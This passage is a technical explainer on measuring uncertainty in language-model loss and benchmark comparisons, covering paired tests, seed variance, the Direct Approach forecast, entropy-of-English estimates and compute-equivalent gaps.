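Ignoring how questions are grouped by passage can make results look far more precise than they are. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points when accounting for the groups and 0.44 when treating the questions as independent. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard errors were 0.51 and 0.46. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 analysis that found typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

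Short test texts give wide intervals. In *Transducing Language Models*, Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) converted token-based models into models that predict one byte at a time and scored them on the first ten paragraphs of WikiText-2, a total of 7,684 bytes. Llama 3.1 8B had a loss of 0.687 bits per byte, with a 95% interval from 0.655 to 0.718, and Phi-4 had a loss of 0.716, with an interval from 0.683 to 0.750. The gap of 0.029 bits per byte is about 0.12 bits per token, yet the intervals overlap by more than half their width. If the resampling behind these intervals drew single bytes instead of whole paragraphs, the true uncertainty is even larger.

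A few paragraphs can noticeably change a model's measured loss. GPT-2 Large's loss was 1.020 bits per byte on ten paragraphs and 1.003 in the most exact version of the calculation, which covered only six of them. The same change in the calculation moved the other three models' losses by at most 0.0001, so GPT-2 Large's loss probably fell because the four dropped paragraphs were harder.

### Comparing two models document by document

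Two models can differ in quality even when their intervals overlap. A document that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so most of the spread in loss between documents is shared. A paired comparison removes the shared part by subtracting one model's loss from the other's on each document. The losses below are invented, in bits per token, for documents of equal length.

| Document | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
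|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 2.07 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 3.40 | 3.41 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 2.70 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 1.90 | 1.88 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 3.05 | 3.01 | 0.04 |
| Average | 2.640 | 2.614 | 0.026 |
| Standard deviation | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.023 |

Treated as separate averages, the two losses have standard errors of 0.28 and 0.29. The standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of the squares, or 0.40, which is far larger than the gap of 0.026. The mean paired difference has a standard error of 0.023/√5, or 0.010, so the gap is 2.5 standard errors. With only five documents, the usual threshold of about two standard errors rises to 2.8, so even the paired result is slightly below the threshold.

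Miller writes the relation between the two methods as

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores. When the correlation is zero, pairing gains nothing. When it is close to 1, almost all of the uncertainty cancels.

Suppose model B leads by 0.01 bits per token on the 500 documents from the earlier example, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.6 bits per token across documents. If we average each model's results separately, the standard error of the lead is 0.027 × √2, or about 0.038, and the 95% interval runs from −0.064 to 0.084. A paired comparison instead uses the difference between the models on each document. If those differences have a standard deviation of only 0.05 bits per token, the standard error is 0.05/√500, or about 0.002, and the interval runs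 from 0.006 to 0.014. Reducing the standard error to half the lead would take about 29,000 documents with separate averages and 100 with a paired comparison.

A spread of 0.05 bits in the per-document differences is plausible only for two closely related models, since it implies a correlation of about 0.997 between their scores. The differences would vary more between models trained on different data, because those models have different strengths. At a spread of 0.2 bits, the paired standard error on 500 documents is 0.009 bits, so a lead of 0.01 bits would be indistinguishable from noise.

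WikiText-2 has 62 documents. If their scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 bits per token, comparing two models by their separate averages gives a standard error of 0.11 for the difference. That is about four times the lead of 0.026 that Gemma 3 27B had over Mixtral 8x7B after adjustment for their tokenizers. A paired comparison uses the difference between the two models on each document. If those differences had a standard deviation of 0.1 bits, the standard error would be 0.013, and the lead would be about two standard errors, which is borderline detectable.

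The bootstrap reaches an interval without a formula. It uses the test documents as a stand-in for all the documents that might have been in the test:

1. For each document, record the length and the total surprisal under both models.
2. Draw as many documents as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Add up the differences in surprisal over the drawn documents and divide by their total length. The result is one possible value of the gap.
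4. Repeat the draw 10,000 times, sort the results, and take the values 2.5% from each end as the limits of a 95% interval.

In the five-document example, drawing documents 2, 5, 5, 1 and 4 gives a gap of 0.024. Each document has to stay whole and keep both models' scores, because drawing single tokens would wrongly treat them as independent, and drawing separately for each model would undo the pairing. *A Calibrated Instrument* follows the same rule when it resamples whole questions together with all their paraphrases.

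Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, where the formula gives nearly the same answer. The bootstrap is more useful when the statistic is complicated, such as a ratio of two perplexities, or when document lengths vary widely. It can't make up for a tiny sample, because ten paragraphs contain no information about the kinds of paragraph that are missing.

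### Variation between training runs

A paired comparison tests two particular trained models. A developer choosing between two training recipes also needs to know whether the recipe that did better would do so again if both models were retrained. A random seed sets a model's initial parameter values, and usually another sets the order of the training data. Changing either seed produces a different model.

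Several groups have measured how much the loss varies as a result. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a small model five times varying both seeds, five times varying only the initial values, and five times varying only the data order. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) used five runs of a still smaller model on much more text. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained a model on three separately drawn pools of text, passing over each pool many times. The first two papers give losses without a unit, presumably in nats, and the table converts all the losses to bits.

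| Study | Parameters | Training text | What varied | Standard deviation, bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300 million | 200 million tokens | initial values and data order | 0.012 |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300 million | 200 million tokens | initial values only | 0.011 |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300 million | 200 million tokens | data order only | 0.010 |
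| *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* | 50 million | 6 billion tokens | both seeds | 0.004 |
| Min | 1.5 billion | 1 billion tokens, 12 to 20 passes | the pool of text | 0.0003 to 0.005 |

These numbers are small, but some are as large as the gaps that people report as improvements. The difference between two runs of the same recipe has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single run, so if a single run's standard deviation is 0.012, two runs would typically end about 0.017 bits per token apart. The lead of 0.01 in the worked example was more than four standard errors from zero, but a difference in seeds alone could have produced it.

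The true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to nearly 3 times the value computed from five runs, so the first three rows can't be ranked. They do indicate that fixing one source of randomness removes little of the variation. A small disturbance at the start is enough to make training end at a different point.

In a comparison of recipes, each training run counts as one observation. With $k$ runs per recipe and a standard deviation of $s$ between runs, the standard error of the difference between the two means is $s\sqrt{2/k}$. With five runs each, that is about 0.008 bits per token for $s$ = 0.012 and 0.0025 for $s$ = 0.004, so a lead of 0.01 would be doubtful in the first case and fairly secure in the second. The difference in Min's main result is much larger than the noise. Training on batches of 64 sequences gave the lowest loss in all three pools, ahead of the next best batch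 size by about 0.03 bits per token, while the runs at those two sizes varied by about 0.002 or less.

Seed noise is usually small, but an occasional run goes badly, and a standard deviation computed from three good runs does not reflect that risk. *Straight to Zero* (2025) trained a 111-million-parameter model with five seeds and scored each on 1.1 billion tokens, enough text to make sampling error negligible. The losses barely varied, except at the highest learning rate, where the training loss sometimes jumped and the model did not fully recover. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained ten models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They flagged any run whose accuracy on one of four benchmarks was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. Two of the 50 runs were flagged, both at the largest size, and both had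 shown spikes in the training loss.

Training runs with similar average scores can still answer individual questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers to multiple-choice questions from models that differed only in their random seeds. The models' accuracies were close, but their agreement on individual questions was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

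Most developers can't afford many full runs, so they estimate the variation between runs with shortcuts of varying quality. *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026) reports the range across three seeds, and warns that this is not a confidence interval and that comparing a gap with it is not a significance test. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took one model 90% of the way through training and finished it three times on different data. Scores on a science benchmark varied by 1.3 points, while the average over ten benchmarks varied by 0.2. Because the three runs shared the first 90% of training, the test probably understates the variation between full runs.

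Pairing runs by seed also helps. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a short warm-up on artificial data before ordinary training, using the same three seeds with and without it. The benchmark average of the ordinary models varied by 0.5 points across seeds, but the warm-up raised it by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points in the three same-seed comparisons. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the gain ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 across seeds.

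### The choice of test text

A standard error describes uncertainty about one population of text. Miller's framework treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from an imaginary, endless supply of similar questions, and the formulas for documents use the same idea. An interval computed from Wikipedia articles therefore applies to other Wikipedia articles, but not to computer code or web forums.

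The gap between two models can change from one kind of text to another by much more than sampling error. Llama 3 70B's clear lead over Llama 2 70B on WikiText-2, for example, almost disappeared on web pages. Adding a million Wikipedia articles to the test would have given a more precise estimate of the lead on Wikipedia, but brought it no closer to the lead on web pages. The only remedy is to score several kinds of text and report each gap separately. For a claim about text in general, the sample size is the number of kinds of text tested.

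Min chose held-out text from the same web collection as the training data. This makes sense for comparing recipes, because every model trained on that collection. It would be a poor way to rank models from different developers, because any trained on similar text would have an advantage.

### Why loss can resolve gaps that benchmarks miss

A benchmark with right-or-wrong answers has a standard error that depends only on its accuracy $a$ and its number of questions $N$:

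$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{N}}$$

With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 53%. The difference between two models tested on different questions has a standard error of 2.2 points. Comparing their answers to the same questions reduces this, since only the questions on which they disagree affect the difference. If they disagree on 100 of the 1,000, the standard error falls to 1 point. A lead of one point would then mean that one model won 55 of the disagreements and the other 45, which could easily happen by chance. According to *evalci* (2026), a program for analyzing benchmark results, many standard test sets are too small to detect the improvements that papers report on them.

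Loss uses much more of what a model computes than accuracy does. Suppose the probability of a correct answer rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while a wrong answer stays at 0.5. The model's best guess is still wrong, so accuracy does not change, but the surprisal of the correct answer falls by 0.58 bits. Scoring a fixed text twice also gives the same loss. *evalci* notes that when a model generates its answers by random sampling, two tests of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. In an idealized case that Miller works through, scoring the probability of the right answer instead of one sampled answer cuts the variance by two thirds.

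Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured how much noise matters in model development. They define a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models, divided by the average score. Its noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over the last few saved versions of a training run, also divided by the average. This noise is substantial. Over the last 30 saved versions of a one-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged over 1.7 points. They also trained 20 models with different initial values or data orders, and found that the benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between saved versions were mostly the ones whose scores varied a lot between the 20 models.

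In one study, replacing each benchmark's usual score with the bits per byte a model needs for the correct answer raised the signal-to-noise ratio on nearly every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 |
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 |
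| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 6.6 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 11.8 | 14.9 |
| Average over 30 benchmarks | 10.0 | 31.5 |

Comparing the probabilities that models give to correct solutions helps most on tasks where small models almost never succeed. When a group of models all fail nearly every competition problem, their scores are close to zero and their order is due to chance, but those probabilities still differ.

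Heineman and colleagues tested whether the clearer signal helps with decisions. They took models trained on 25 different collections of text and checked how often any two collections ranked in the same order at 150 million parameters as at one billion. On Minerva MATH, the usual score preserved the order 51% of the time, which is about chance, and bits per byte preserved it 90% of the time. Because they used the same score for the small and large models, this shows that rankings by loss are stable as models grow, but it doesn't show whether the same collections would win on accuracy. Bits per byte was also not always better. When they used small models to predict a larger one's score on the reading test SQuAD, switching to bits per byte raised the error from 7.6% to 27.8%.

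Min found the same contrast in October 2026. Loss on 100 million held-out tokens gave a smooth curve with a single best batch size for each model size. Accuracy on eight common benchmarks fluctuated between checkpoints, and the curves often had no clear minimum or maximum. Bits per byte on the same benchmarks was smoother, and where it gave a clear best batch size, that size was close to the best one for held-out loss.

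### Real gaps that may not matter

In one of Min's experiments, the model with the worse loss scored higher on a benchmark. Min tried a method in which several groups of processors train separate copies of a model and merge them at intervals. At the longest training time, the merged model's held-out loss was 0.053 bits per token worse than that of a model trained in the ordinary way on batches of 512 sequences. This gap is more than ten times the largest variation between pools in the earlier test, so it reflects a real difference in average prediction. The merged model nevertheless scored 45.8% on HellaSwag, compared with 40.7% for the ordinary one. It scored higher at every training time Min compared, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

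A gap can be real but too small to matter. With enough documents, a paired comparison will detect any nonzero difference. If the per-document differences have a standard deviation of 0.05 bits per token, 50,000 documents give a standard error of about 0.0002. A lead of 0.001 bits per token would then be more than four standard errors from zero, but it would lower perplexity by only 0.07%.

The remedy is to decide on the smallest gap that matters before looking at the results, as *A Calibrated Instrument* does when it sets its limits for treating two models as equivalent. Min uses a similar tolerance to estimate when to stop training, counting a loss within 0.001 nats of the minimum, about 0.1% in perplexity, as good enough. An evaluator can then compare the whole interval with the limit. Suppose that limit is 0.02 bits per token. The interval of 0.006 to 0.014 from the 500-document example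 lies entirely above zero and below 0.02, so the lead is real but negligible. The interval of −0.064 to 0.084 from the separate averages includes both zero and gaps well above the limit, so the test was too weak to establish whether the gap matters.

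## What a small difference adds up to over a long text

If one model is better than another by an average of 0.01 bits per token, the total difference grows with the length of the text. This total is the number of bits the better model would save in compressing the text. It also measures the evidence for that model over the other, because it converts directly into odds.

### Bits as odds

Take a text $x$ of $n$ tokens, and suppose model B has a lower cross-entropy on it than model A. Subtracting one total surprisal from the other gives

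$$\log_2 \frac{p_B(x)}{p_A(x)} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(s_i^A - s_i^B\right) = n\,(H_A - H_B)$$

The fraction on the left is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the text is under B than under A. The gap in bits per token is therefore the average log-likelihood ratio per token.

A gap of 0.01 bits per token adds up to 10 bits over a text of 1,000 tokens, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Suppose someone tossed a coin to choose one of the two models and then sampled the text from it. Before reading the text, the odds that it came from B are 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, we multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio, so after reading the text they are about 1,000 to 1.

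At a gap of 0.01 bits per token, each further 100 tokens doubles the odds. A text of 100 tokens gives odds of 2 to 1, while a text of 10,000 tokens gives 100 bits, or more than 10³⁰ to 1. At a gap of 0.001 bits per token, reaching the same odds would take ten times as much text. When the two models use different tokenizers, the same calculation works with the gap in bits per byte and the length in bytes.

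The effect on compression is much smaller. A model with a loss of 2 bits per token compresses 1,000 tokens to 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes, so saving 10 bits shortens the file by 0.5%, a little over one byte.

The odds look overwhelming because they compare two exact hypotheses, that the text is a sample from B and that it is a sample from A. If a person wrote the text, both are false, and the ratio only shows which model fits the text better. Over the 500 documents of 1,000 tokens in the previous section, B's lead of 0.01 bits per token adds up to 5,000 bits, or odds of 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ to 1, yet the lead was only about 4.5 standard errors from zero. The lead varied between documents with a standard deviation of 0.05 bits per token, or 50 bits per document, five times the average lead of 10 bits. If the lead follows a bell curve across documents, A gives the higher probability to about 42% of them.

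The odds also don't show how good either model is at a task. A 10-bit lead can come from a single token, such as a surname to which B gives a probability of 1/4 and A gives 1/4096, or from 20 paragraph breaks that B predicts half a bit better each. It can also come from B following the argument of the text better, which might help it answer questions.

### Telling a model's text from human text

The same calculation applies when one of the two hypotheses is that a person wrote the text. On human text, the average evidence per token for "human" over "model" is the KL divergence from human text to the model, which is the model's reducible loss. If that loss is 0.1 bits per token, a reader who knows both sets of probabilities exactly gets, on average, 10 bits of evidence from 100 tokens of human text.

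Such a reader can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. To be 90% sure from even odds, the reader needs odds of 9 to 1, or 3.17 bits. A reader who stops there is wrong one time in ten, having drifted to the wrong threshold, so the average evidence at the stopping point is 0.9 × 3.17 − 0.1 × 3.17, or 2.54 bits. In general, for a confidence level $\gamma$ and a reducible loss of $D$ bits per token, the average number of tokens the reader needs is about

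$$k \approx \frac{(2\gamma - 1)\,\log_2 \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}}{D}$$

Human readers are much worse than this ideal. If a reader extracts only one fiftieth of the evidence in each token, $k$ is 50 times larger.

| Reducible loss, bits per token | Tokens for an ideal reader to be 90% sure | Tokens to be 99% sure | Tokens for a reader 50 times slower to be 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 65 | 1,270 |
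| 0.01 | 254 | 650 | 12,700 |
| 0.001 | 2,540 | 6,500 | 127,000 |

The essay *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* describes a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, as a sequential test of this kind. Halving a model's reducible loss doubles the time it can go undetected. Total loss has no such simple relation to that time, because most of it is uncertainty inherent in human text.

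### The Direct Approach

Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, used this reasoning to forecast how much computation it would take to train a model that can do human work. They call the method the Direct Approach. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, set it out in four steps:

1. If an expert judge can't tell a model's work on a task from a skilled person's, the model is at least as competent at the task as that person.
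2. The number of tokens that the judge needs depends on the model's reducible loss, as in the formula above, and on how much slower the judge is than an ideal reader.
3. Each task has a length over which the model must stay indistinguishable. For a scientific paper, this might be roughly the length of a paper.
4. The required length fixes the reducible loss that the model must reach, and a scaling law, a formula fitted to the losses of smaller models, converts that loss into training compute.

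Barnett and Besiroglu call the number of tokens in the second step the model's k-performance. In their example, a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves to reliably tell a chess program from another grandmaster. Most games are over by then, so the program probably plays at grandmaster level or better.

The method gives an upper bound on training compute, because a model can be competent without being indistinguishable from a person. For example, a program can play excellent Go in a style that no human would use. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* describes the approach as an upper limit on how hard it is to train a model that reasons reliably over long texts, not as a prediction that developers will train models to copy people exactly. The scaling law reaches the entropy floor only with infinite compute, but the post explains that a model reaches human-level performance a small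 distance above the floor, and the method estimates that distance.

The estimate depends heavily on two numbers that Barnett and Besiroglu got by asking Epoch staff to guess. For the judge's slowdown, the staff's 15th and 85th percentiles were about 10 and 289. For the length over which a model must stay indistinguishable before it could transform the economy, they were 3,129 and 141,714 tokens. With the middle values, a slowdown of about 53 and a length of about 21,000 tokens, the model would need a reducible loss of about 0.0064 bits per token at 90% confidence. That requirement ranges from 0.0002 bits per token, with a slowdown of 10 and a length of 141,714 tokens, to 0.23, with a slowdown of 289 and a length of 3,129 tokens, which is more than a thousand times as much.

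The forecast was therefore wide, and it gave some probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used without producing such a model. Barnett and Besiroglu revised it to account for this. They called the numbers highly speculative and proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown, in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. *Now this is forecasting*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how much the forecast changes when these inputs vary.

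In a review published by Epoch, Sempere (2023) identified two key assumptions: that a model performs at human level if its work is indistinguishable from a human's, and that models will keep improving as current scaling laws predict. The first seems reasonable if the judge is an expert with time to check the work, but a judge who reads quickly for style could accept a scientific paper with a fatal error in its analysis. The assumption also depends on whose work the model matches, since a model that perfectly imitates the average web page has matched the average web author, who is not a skilled scientist.

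Another objection is that cross-entropy measures how well a model predicts human text, but the judge in the Direct Approach reads text that the model wrote. The evidence in that text is measured by a different KL divergence, from the model to the human distribution. Suppose a model is perfect except for a 1% chance at every token of writing something that no person would write. This raises its cross-entropy on human text by only 0.0145 bits per token, so an ideal reader of human text would need about 450 tokens to be 99% sure that the model did not write it. A reader of the model's own text would see an impossible token after 100 tokens on average, and would then be certain that no person wrote the text. The two divergences are nearly equal when the distributions are close everywhere, but a language model that sometimes goes badly wrong when it writes at length doesn't meet that condition.

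The Direct Approach also treats the constant in a fitted scaling law as the entropy of human text. If that constant is above the true entropy, the method understates the reducible loss, and a judge would recognise the model sooner than predicted. The next question is therefore how low the loss on human text could go.

### Estimates of the entropy floor

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the first well-known estimate of the entropy of English in 1951. He had people read a passage and guess the next letter until they got it right, and he recorded the number of guesses. Mahoney describes an experiment that used passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, written with only 27 symbols, the letters and the space. The guesser saw the 100 preceding characters and could use a dictionary and tables of letter frequencies.

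Let $p_r$ be the share of letters that took exactly $r$ guesses. Shannon proved that the entropy $H$, in bits per character, satisfies

$$\sum_r r\,(p_r - p_{r+1})\log_2 r \;\le\; H \;\le\; \sum_r p_r \log_2 \frac{1}{p_r}$$

The upper limit is the entropy of the guess counts. The text's entropy can't exceed it, because a perfect copy of the guesser could recover every letter from the counts. Suppose a person needs one guess for 80% of letters, two for 10%, three for 5% and four for 5%. By the formula, the entropy is then between 0.50 and 1.02 bits per character.

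Shannon's results put the entropy of English between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, and people usually quote his estimate as 1 bit. If all 27 symbols (26 letters and the space) were equally likely, each would carry 4.75 bits. In 1978, Cover and King got tighter limits by having people bet on the next letter instead of only guessing it.

These experiments used at most a few hundred letters. Brown and colleagues replaced the human guesser with a model that predicted each word from the previous two. They trained it on 583 million words and tested it on the nearly 6 million characters of the Brown Corpus, a varied collection of American prose from 1961. The result was 1.75 bits per character, of which 1.61 came from predicting the words, 0.08 from spelling words outside the vocabulary, 0.04 from capital letters and 0.02 from spacing. This figure covers 95 printable characters, including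 punctuation and capitals, so it is not directly comparable with Shannon's estimates, which used 27 symbols. Brown and colleagues thought people probably predict English better than their simple model did.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the experiment with four language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and much longer contexts, up to about 10,000 characters. They measured how the average surprisal falls as a model sees more of the preceding text. On web pages from C4, it was still falling slowly at 10,000 characters, whereas Shannon had thought that the entropy levels off after about 100. Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters, which suggests that the decline is a property of the text. Character counts in C4, which don't depend on any language model, support this because they show weak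 correlations between characters thousands of positions apart.

For texts with no sign of a plateau, Scheibner and colleagues conclude that any entropy remaining at long contexts must be below half a bit per character. Their results are compatible with a 1990 conjecture that the entropy per character eventually falls to zero. Poetry was less predictable than web pages or Wikipedia, and its loss seemed to level off. Some of these differences may come from the training data, since a model trained on many copies of a legal notice will predict that notice very well.

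*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) gives a mathematical model of the slow decline, in which a reader gradually learns the particular grammar of a text. Measurements at long contexts have noise of about ±0.02 bits per character, or about 0.1 bits per token, and any extrapolation to unlimited context starts from these noisy measurements.

Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, measured a loss of 2.56 nats, or 3.69 bits, per token for Llama 3.3 70B on 925 short stories from Reddit. At three to four characters per token, this is between 0.9 and 1.2 bits per character, close to Shannon's estimate. The agreement depends partly on the choice of text, because the stories are at most about 2,500 tokens long and fiction is harder to predict than most web pages. Zhong and colleagues found lower rates for children's stories and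 higher rates for modern poetry.

The estimates differ between kinds of text and lengths of context, so a floor for "English" means little unless it comes with both.

### One gap measured against different floors

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) estimates a loss floor for experiments with small models that predict educational web text one byte at a time, using up to 512 bytes of context. Extrapolating the losses of publicly released models under the same context limit gave a floor of 0.593 bits per byte. Two large base models from Chinese developers came fairly close. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base scored 0.638, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base scored 0.682.

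The gap between the two models is 0.044 bits per byte, or about 0.18 bits per token, which makes Kimi's loss 6.5% lower than DeepSeek's. If the lowest possible loss is 0.593 bits per byte, DeepSeek's reducible loss is 0.089 bits per byte and Kimi's is 0.044, about half as much.

Over 1,000 bytes of text, the gap adds up to 44 bits of evidence for Kimi over DeepSeek, or odds of about 20 trillion to 1. An ideal reader would need about 73 bytes of a human passage to be 99% sure that DeepSeek did not write it, and about 147 bytes to be as sure that Kimi did not.

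The estimate that Kimi removes half of DeepSeek's reducible loss depends on the assumed floor, $E$. The share removed is the gap between the two models' losses divided by DeepSeek's reducible loss, which is its loss minus $E$.

| Assumed floor, bits per byte | Kimi's reducible loss | DeepSeek's reducible loss | Share that Kimi removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.638 | 0.682 | 6.5% |
| 0.400 | 0.238 | 0.282 | 16% |
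| 0.500 | 0.138 | 0.182 | 24% |
| 0.550 | 0.088 | 0.132 | 34% |
| 0.593 | 0.044 | 0.089 | 50% |
| 0.620 | 0.018 | 0.062 | 72% |
| 0.638 | 0 | 0.044 | 100% |

The floor can't be higher than 0.638, because Kimi has already reached that loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a range of 0.593 to 0.638 for the floor on this text, so they don't test anything below 0.593. The floor also affects how much training compute DeepSeek would need to catch up with Kimi, since scaling laws describe how the loss above the floor shrinks.

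A separate test shows that a much lower floor is plausible. For 96 passages from web pages collected in August 2026, the researchers fitted one common floor to the losses of 28 model groups from five families. The best fit was 0.458 bits per byte, but floors from 0.375 to 0.508 fitted the data nearly as well. Because the floor cannot be higher than a loss that a model has already achieved, they lowered the top of this range to 0.481, the lowest loss on the passages. The bottom of the range is 18% below the best fit. If the true floor for the 512-byte contexts were also 18% below the estimate of 0.593, Kimi would have removed 23% of DeepSeek's reducible loss instead of half.

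The order of the two models reversed on the August 2026 pages, where DeepSeek scored 0.481 bits per byte and Kimi 0.491, with contexts of up to 1,024 tokens. The gap is only 1.9% of Kimi's loss, but it is 28% of Kimi's reducible loss with the best-fitting floor, 8% with the lowest floor and 100% with the highest. The two tests differed in text and context length, so the reversal could have several causes. Kimi may make better use of short contexts, or its training data may have included more of the older educational text. The recent sample is small, so a lead of 0.009 bits per byte could also be due to chance.

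The uncertainty about the floor is a serious problem for the Direct Approach, because no measurement of a model's loss could currently show that it had reached the target. The range from 0.375 to 0.481 bits per byte is about 0.4 bits per token wide. With the middle values of the Epoch guesses, a model would need a reducible loss of 0.0064 bits per token, less than a sixtieth of that range. With the slow judge and the short text, the requirement was 0.23 bits per token. If the floor is 0.593 bits per byte, Kimi's reducible loss is about 0.18 bits per token, so it would already have met that requirement.

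### Why a large total need not mean failure

A model with a reducible loss of 0.1 bits per token differs from the human distribution by 100 bits over a response of 1,000 tokens, and by 1,000 bits over 10,000 tokens. Such a large total doesn't mean that the model can hardly ever produce a good response. If it did, models would be useless for long tasks.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, show why this does not follow. They study best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses to a prompt and an automatic check picks the best one. For this to work, the model has to give good responses a high enough probability to produce at least one of them in N attempts. They therefore define a quantity called coverage. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ in the training data's distribution, and $\hat\pi(y \mid x)$ its probability under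 the model. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

for a response drawn from the data's distribution. This is the share of responses that the model makes at least N times too rare, so lower is better.

The KL divergence over a whole response, in nats, limits this share:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\ln(N/e)}$$

The limit is nearly useless for long responses. If the divergence is 100 bits, or 69 nats, guaranteeing that at most 10% of responses are out of reach would take about 10³⁰¹ attempts. Chen and colleagues also prove that the divergence can grow in proportion to response length, even for a very simple model with one adjustable parameter.

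The KL divergence is the average of the log ratio over all responses, while coverage depends on how many responses have a large ratio. Suppose one model makes every response too rare by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Another gives 99% of responses the right probability and makes the remaining 1% too rare by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Both have a divergence of about 100 bits, but the first would practically never produce any of the responses in the data, while the second would produce almost all of them as often as it should.

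In an even simpler case from Chen and colleagues, an event with a small true probability doesn't occur in the training data, so the model that fits the data best gives it probability zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, even though the model misses only that small share of outcomes.

They tested this by training models on a graph reasoning task with responses of three lengths. At the end of training, the KL divergence over a response was proportional to its length, but coverage was about the same at all three lengths, and best-of-N sampling still succeeded. Within a single training run, the KL divergence fell steadily while coverage sometimes got worse. Both measures predicted success about equally well when N was small, but coverage predicted it better when N was large.

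The result concerns an artificial task, and it assumes that correct responses are reasonably common in the data's distribution. Chen and colleagues could compute coverage because they knew the true probabilities, which nobody knows for human text. They therefore also propose choosing between saved versions of a model with a tournament of pairwise comparisons, which does not require those probabilities. On the graph task, the tournament picked versions that did better at best-of-N sampling than the version with the lowest KL divergence.

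## What a difference is worth in training compute

Developers can nearly always lower a model's loss by training it with more compute. The loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, so we can restate a gap between two models as its compute-equivalent, the extra compute that the weaker model would need to catch up. This converts hundredths of a bit into an amount of compute that a developer can weigh, but the amount depends on the shape of the curve, and several curves fit the same data.

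### From a gap to a ratio

A scaling law is a formula for the loss of a model in terms of what went into it. The form that Henighan and colleagues used is

$$L(x) = E + \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{a}$$

Here $x$ is either the training compute, the number of parameters or the amount of training text, and $E$ is the entropy floor. Researchers find the constants $x_0$ and $a$ by training many models and fitting the curve to their losses. Doubling $x$ multiplies the reducible loss by $2^{-a}$. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in training, which researchers usually approximate as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

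Suppose a model has a loss of $L_A$ and we want to know how much more compute would bring it down to $L_B$. Solving the law for $x$ at each loss and dividing gives

$$\frac{x_B}{x_A} = \left(\frac{L_A - E}{L_B - E}\right)^{1/a}$$

The constant $x_0$ cancels, so the only constants needed are the floor $E$ and the exponent $a$. For a small gap $g$, the fractional increase in compute is about $g / \big(a\,(L_A - E)\big)$.

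Henighan and colleagues give a law for language, taken from the results of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in which loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.048, with no floor. A gap of 0.1 bits per token is 0.0693 nats. For a model with a loss of 2 nats per token, closing that gap takes (2/1.9307) to the power 1/0.048, or about 2.1, times the compute. A gap of 0.01 bits is worth about 7.5% more compute. Because the exponent is so small, halving the loss from 2 nats to 1 would take nearly two million times the compute under this law.

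### What a floor does to the price

A law without a floor can't hold forever, because it allows the loss to fall to zero. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* points out that the researchers who proposed the pure power law for language in 2020 already expected it to break down eventually. It also rewrites the law from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla experiments in terms of the number of operations $C$:

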